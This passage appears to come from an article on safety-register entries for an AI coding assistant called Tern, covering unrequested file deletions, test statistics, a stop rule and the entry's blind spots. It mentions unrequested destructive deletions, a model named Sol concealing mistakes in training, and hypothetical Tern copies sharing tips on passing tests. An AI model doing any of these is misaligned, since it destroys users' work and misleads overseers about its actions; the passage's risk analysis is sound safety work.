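| Owner | The head of the permissions team, who can switch off deletion |
| Stop rule | Switch off deletion for everyone after 11 unrequested deletions in a week, or after one that a snapshot can't undo |
| Revise when | The model, system prompt, permissions or confirmation screen changes, or the stop rule takes effect |

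Readers can use the version and permissions to check whether the entry applies to them. Someone who has given Tern access to the whole computer can see that the company tested a different setup. OpenAI's warning about Sol didn't include this information.

The test results let a user judge the risk. A programmer who runs ten sessions every working day runs about 2,500 a year. At the upper bound from the retest, the chance of at least one unrequested deletion in that year is about 30 per cent. The true chance may be much lower, but that figure gives a programmer good reason to keep a backup, while "may delete files" is too vague to do so.

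The two tests are weaker evidence for the controls than they look. If the confirmation step did nothing and two deletions were going to happen somewhere in the 40,000 sessions, both would fall in the first half by chance one time in four. If the company had run 50,000 sessions in each test and seen five deletions in the first and none in the second, chance alone would produce that split only about 3 per cent of the time. An accurate entry would describe the improvement as likely but unproven.

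The retest result also depends on who answered the confirmation requests. If the company used paid testers who read each one carefully, the result will be better than it would be in normal use, because a busy customer will approve some without looking. The retest also doesn't show whether the snapshots work, because they don't prevent deletions. To test them, the company should delete files on purpose and check that they come back.

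An owner named in the document also needs the authority to act. Here, one person can turn off deletion without first having to settle whether users like the product.

The stop rule comes from the retest. With 70,000 sessions a week, a rate at the upper bound would produce about 10.5 unrequested deletions, so a week with 11 suggests that Tern may be doing worse than the test allowed. The company sets the number in advance because it will be under pressure to explain away a bad week. It should count deletions using the snapshot system rather than complaints, since many people will restore a file and say nothing. The system can log each restored file, and staff can check which of those the user had asked Tern to delete.

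The last field states when the claim lapses. If a new model replaces the old one in Tern, the figures are out of date until somebody repeats the test. The company should also withdraw the entry for any customer who fine-tunes the model.

The same 20,000 sessions can be used to test for many hazards, so the testing costs less than it may seem. A company could search them for leaked passwords and disabled tests as well as deletions. STPA would help it decide which dangerous actions to list. For a product with a few tools, a few dozen entries might cover most of those actions.

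### What the entry still can't cover

Tern's entry gives the number of deletions but not how severe they were. Two deletions might remove a pair of temporary files or two years of somebody's work, so the entry should also give the worst loss in the test. Even then, 20,000 sessions are too few to reveal a disaster that happens once in a million sessions. At 10,000 sessions a day, that disaster would happen about once every three months.

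The definition also leaves things out. If Tern fills a file with nonsense, that doesn't count as a deletion. If a customer connects Tern to a database, as Lemos did with Codex, a snapshot of the project folder won't restore lost records. Readers can at least see from the permissions field that the company did not test Tern with a database, but some will connect one anyway.

The counts are only as accurate as the record behind them. OpenAI found Sol trying to conceal mistakes during training, so a developer should compare the folder before and after each session rather than ask the assistant what it deleted. There is no equally simple way to check whether an assistant has misled someone about its work.

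An entry like this also doesn't help with a hazard nobody has thought of. Suppose several copies of Tern work in the same project and start leaving each other tips in the code comments on how to pass the company's tests. Tern has deleted nothing, asked for no confirmation and stayed inside its folder, so every figure in the entry would still be correct.
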